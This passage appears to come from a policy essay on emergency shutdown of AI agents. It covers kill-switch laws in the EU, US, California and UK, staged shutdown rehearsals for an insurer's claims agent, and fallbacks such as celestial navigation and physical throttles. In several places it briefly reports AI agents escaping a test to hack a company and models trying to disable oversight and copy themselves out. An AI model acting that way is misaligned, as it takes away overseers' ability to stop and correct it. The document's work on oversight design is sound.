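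People will use that permission only if it doesn't harm them, and they will probably judge the risk by what happens to the first person who uses it. Reviewers should ask whether the evidence at the time justified the stop, even if there turned out to be no fault. The insurer can charge the cost of a stop to a central budget so that it doesn't worsen the claims department's figures. This protection must have limits, since someone who stops the agent every week for no reason needs more training.

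### Four approaches to a legal power to stop

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act has the most detail on human overseers of any of the main rules now in force or under discussion. It requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, reverse their output, and stop them safely with a button or similar control. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

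The EU has postponed Article 14 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as lifts. The European Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, while digital-rights groups objected that the delay would leave people unprotected for longer. Parts of the article may achieve little even once it applies. For example, it calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but the students in Skitka's flight experiment often followed their aid's bad advice despite knowing it could be wrong.

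The U.S. House of Representatives' proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is aimed at developers. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026, days after an agent built on OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and earned their providers at least $500 million in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the ability to cut off particular users, stop the system from producing output, and shut it down completely.

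The Department of Homeland Security could order such a step once it determined that a serious incident had occurred. Such incidents include interference with a shutdown, concealment from a monitor, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. A system's pursuit of a goal its developer didn't intend would also count, so the government wouldn't always have to wait for harm. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, which is right when delay is dangerous.

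The bill's supporters argue that no law currently guarantees that developers can shut their systems down. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), one supporter, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, says that companies able to stop their agents will release products faster, because "brakes are the reason cars go fast". *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (TechRepublic, 2026) raises the concern that a shutdown would interrupt businesses that depend on the models. The bill partly addresses this by directing the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require gentler steps, such as slowing a system down or moving work to an earlier version.

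Its details leave several gaps:

- Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is far too long if the government learns of it only from the report.
- The largest penalty for defying an order is $20 million a day. A developer that earns $20 billion a year from a system takes in about $55 million a day, so the fine alone might not make it stop, though the government could also go to court.
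- Incidents during structured testing don't count. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the Hugging Face breach began in a test of that kind and involved an unreleased model. A lawyer might answer that the test ended when the agent reached another company's computers, but the bill doesn't settle the point.

Lieu wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends, but in late November it was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Other members have since proposed their own versions, including a Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency write standards for controlling agents, and an AI Emergency Button Act (McEachran, 2026, *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*).

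California is studying the idea first. Governor Gavin Newsom's order of September 2026 asks experts to consider a shutoff, alongside independent audits, but doesn't require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Kay (2026), in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations*, reports that a kill switch might not be technically feasible. Feasibility depends on what the switch has to stop. A developer can withdraw its own models from everyone, as Anthropic showed in June, but it can't switch off copies running on other people's machines.

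The British Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed giving a minister the power to shut down a data centre or the AI systems in it. The UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* would require the minister to have reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped compromise important networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk. A company whose premises or systems the government had shut down could ask the High Court to vary the order or award compensation. Compensation would shift some of the cost of stopping away from the company, as in the table above.

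The government rejected such proposals in September. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models there wouldn't prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly said a British switch would do little against superintelligent AI built in the United States. Some members of the House of Lords want emergency powers to protect national security, but *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the view that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

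The government's objection is a good reason not to expect too much from a national switch, but a weaker reason to have none, because Sobel's amendment covers AI running in data centres that a British minister could close. The government has since moved closer to its critics on the goal. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, Andy Burnham calls for an international agreement under which people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, but he doesn't propose a power to order a shutdown.

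| | Status in early December 2026 | Who could stop what | Are rehearsals compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but not yet applicable | Overseers could halt a high-risk system | No |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Developers could shut down their largest systems, and the government could order them to | No |
| California's order | In force | Nobody gains a new power yet | No |
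| Sobel's UK amendment | Opposed by the government | A minister could shut down a data centre or its AI | Yes |

### Rehearsing a shutdown

Only Sobel's amendment would require regular emergency exercises to check that a data centre can receive an order and carry it out. It also calls for a review before the centre restarts.

In June 2026, Anthropic's customers in effect went through an unrehearsed shutdown. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. According to the University of Surrey, users in allied countries lost access without warning and waited more than two weeks to get it back. An operator that rents its AI can therefore lose it through a decision it had no part in, and is better prepared for that if it has rehearsed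 its own shutdown.

The insurer could build up to a full rehearsal in stages, fixing what each one reveals before starting the next:

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| On paper | Staff talk through a suspected fault and phone everyone on the list | Old phone numbers and unclear authority |
| On a copy | Someone stops a test version of the agent while it handles invented claims | Tasks that the stop doesn't cover |
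| One region for an hour | Someone stops the live agent in one region on a quiet morning | Connections that the copy lacked, and subcontracted agents that carry on |
| Everything for an hour | Staff stop the whole agent at an announced time | Other systems that turn out to need the agent |
| Everything for a day | The head of claims gets a trigger with little notice and has to give the order | Whether managers hesitate, and whether the fallback copes |

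At each live stage the insurer should measure:

- the time from the trigger to the order, and from the order to the agent's last action;
- the number of payments that went out after the order;
- how many claims the handlers settled, and how many they got wrong;
- the time it took to restart the agent and clear the backlog.

The backlog can last much longer than the stop, because the restarted agent will be busy with new claims and the handlers will have to clear the old ones. With 1,000 claims arriving a day, as before, the handlers would need two and a half days to clear the backlog from a one-day stop and more than 12 days to clear the backlog from a five-day stop.

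The agent's own log isn't good enough evidence that it stopped. One supporter of the American bill, Hamza Chaudhry, says that advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. The insurer should check the bank's records and network traffic instead. Similarly, under the American bill, a company would have to confirm that it had obeyed an order, and the government would then verify this by audit or inspection.

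A few successful rehearsals are weak evidence that a stop will work. Four successes in a row are still consistent with a stop that fails 53% of the time, by the formula for planted errors. The timings and the list of things that went wrong are therefore more useful than the number of passes.

### When the rehearsal does the damage

The Chernobyl disaster of 26 April 1986 began with a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the emergency generators started. Engineers had already disconnected the emergency cooling system when a grid controller in Kyiv asked the plant to keep supplying electricity. This delayed the test by about nine hours and left it to a night shift with little time to prepare. The reactor lost far more power than planned and became unstable, but the crew went ahead with the test. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, a design flaw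 in the control rods briefly sped up the reaction, and the reactor exploded.

An insurer can't cause anything so terrible by pausing its payments, but the same precautions apply. Staff should keep other safeguards switched on during a rehearsal, and the people who prepared for it should carry it out. They should agree beforehand on when to cancel it, such as if a storm doubles the number of claims. Someone who isn't running the rehearsal should have the authority to end it, because those running it will want to finish.

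We can use the earlier example to work out how much risk from a rehearsal is acceptable. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a fault that would cause a loss of 500 unless stopped, and that yearly rehearsals raise the chance that the stop works from 60% to 90%. The expected yearly loss falls from 4 to 1, a saving of 3. If a rehearsal costs 1, it is worth doing as long as its chance of causing a loss of 500 is below 2/500, or 0.4%. If the chance is higher, the operator can rehearse on a copy or on a smaller part of the system.

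### The US Navy goes back to the stars

Some operators have had to recover a skill or a control they had given up. In 1998 the US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation, which uses a sextant to work out a ship's position from the sun and stars, because satellite navigation (GPS) was easier and far more precise. The rest of the Navy ended its training in 2006, then brought it back for navigation officers in 2011. The Academy resumed teaching it in 2015.

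The Navy had come to worry that an enemy could jam GPS or feed ships false signals. Navigating by the stars avoids this risk, though it doesn't work when clouds hide them. A sextant gives a position to within a mile or two, which is too imprecise for entering a harbour but accurate enough for crossing an ocean.

The US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for civilian ships, had kept teaching celestial navigation because its students needed it to pass their licensing exam. That requirement had in effect maintained part of the Navy's fallback at no cost to the Navy, because the country still had teachers, textbooks and working sextants when the Navy changed its mind.

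The Academy brought the subject back with lessons that initially took only about three hours. Given how quickly Mengelkoch's trainees forgot their procedures, three hours of lessons won't produce officers who can navigate a destroyer by the stars years later. The officers will at least know what the method involves, and they can improve if they are required to practise aboard ship.

### Physical throttles after the *John S. McCain*

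The destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore on 21 August 2017, and ten sailors died. The destroyer's crew used touchscreens to steer and to control the engines' speed. Shortly before the collision, the captain tried to lighten the helmsman's work by giving control of the engines to a second sailor at the next station. The crew accidentally transferred the steering to that station too, and the helmsman reported that he had lost steering.

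The captain ordered the ship to slow down. The screen had a separate throttle for each propeller, and the crew hadn't linked them, so at first only the left propeller slowed. This helped turn the ship left, into the tanker's path. The crew worked out how to regain steering, but too late to avoid the collision, which happened about three minutes after the helmsman's report.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious American transport accidents, blamed the Navy's poor oversight of training and procedures. It also found that the touchscreens made mistakes more likely. A sailor using a pair of physical levers can feel whether both have moved.

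The Navy then asked its crews about the controls, and many wanted the levers back. In August 2019 it announced that it would fit physical throttles to destroyers that had the touchscreen system. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who ran shipbuilding programmes, said the Navy had made the controls too complex.

This was possible because the throttle only sends instructions to the engines, so the engines and propellers could stay as they were and the new levers could come as a kit. The Navy also owned the ships and could order the change on its own. It had to pay for new equipment on each ship and for the time to install and test it, but the collision had already done more than $100 million of damage to the *McCain* alone.

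The Navy made both reversals without giving up automation. It restored an older skill in one case and an older control in the other, and its ships kept both GPS and their computerised bridges. Ukraine's power companies had likewise depended on old hand controls.

Unlike most businesses, the Navy also had no customers to lose when an officer spent three hours using a sextant, and a destroyer with levers is no slower than one with touchscreens. A stock exchange could probably make a similar change only if its regulator required all exchanges to do so at once.
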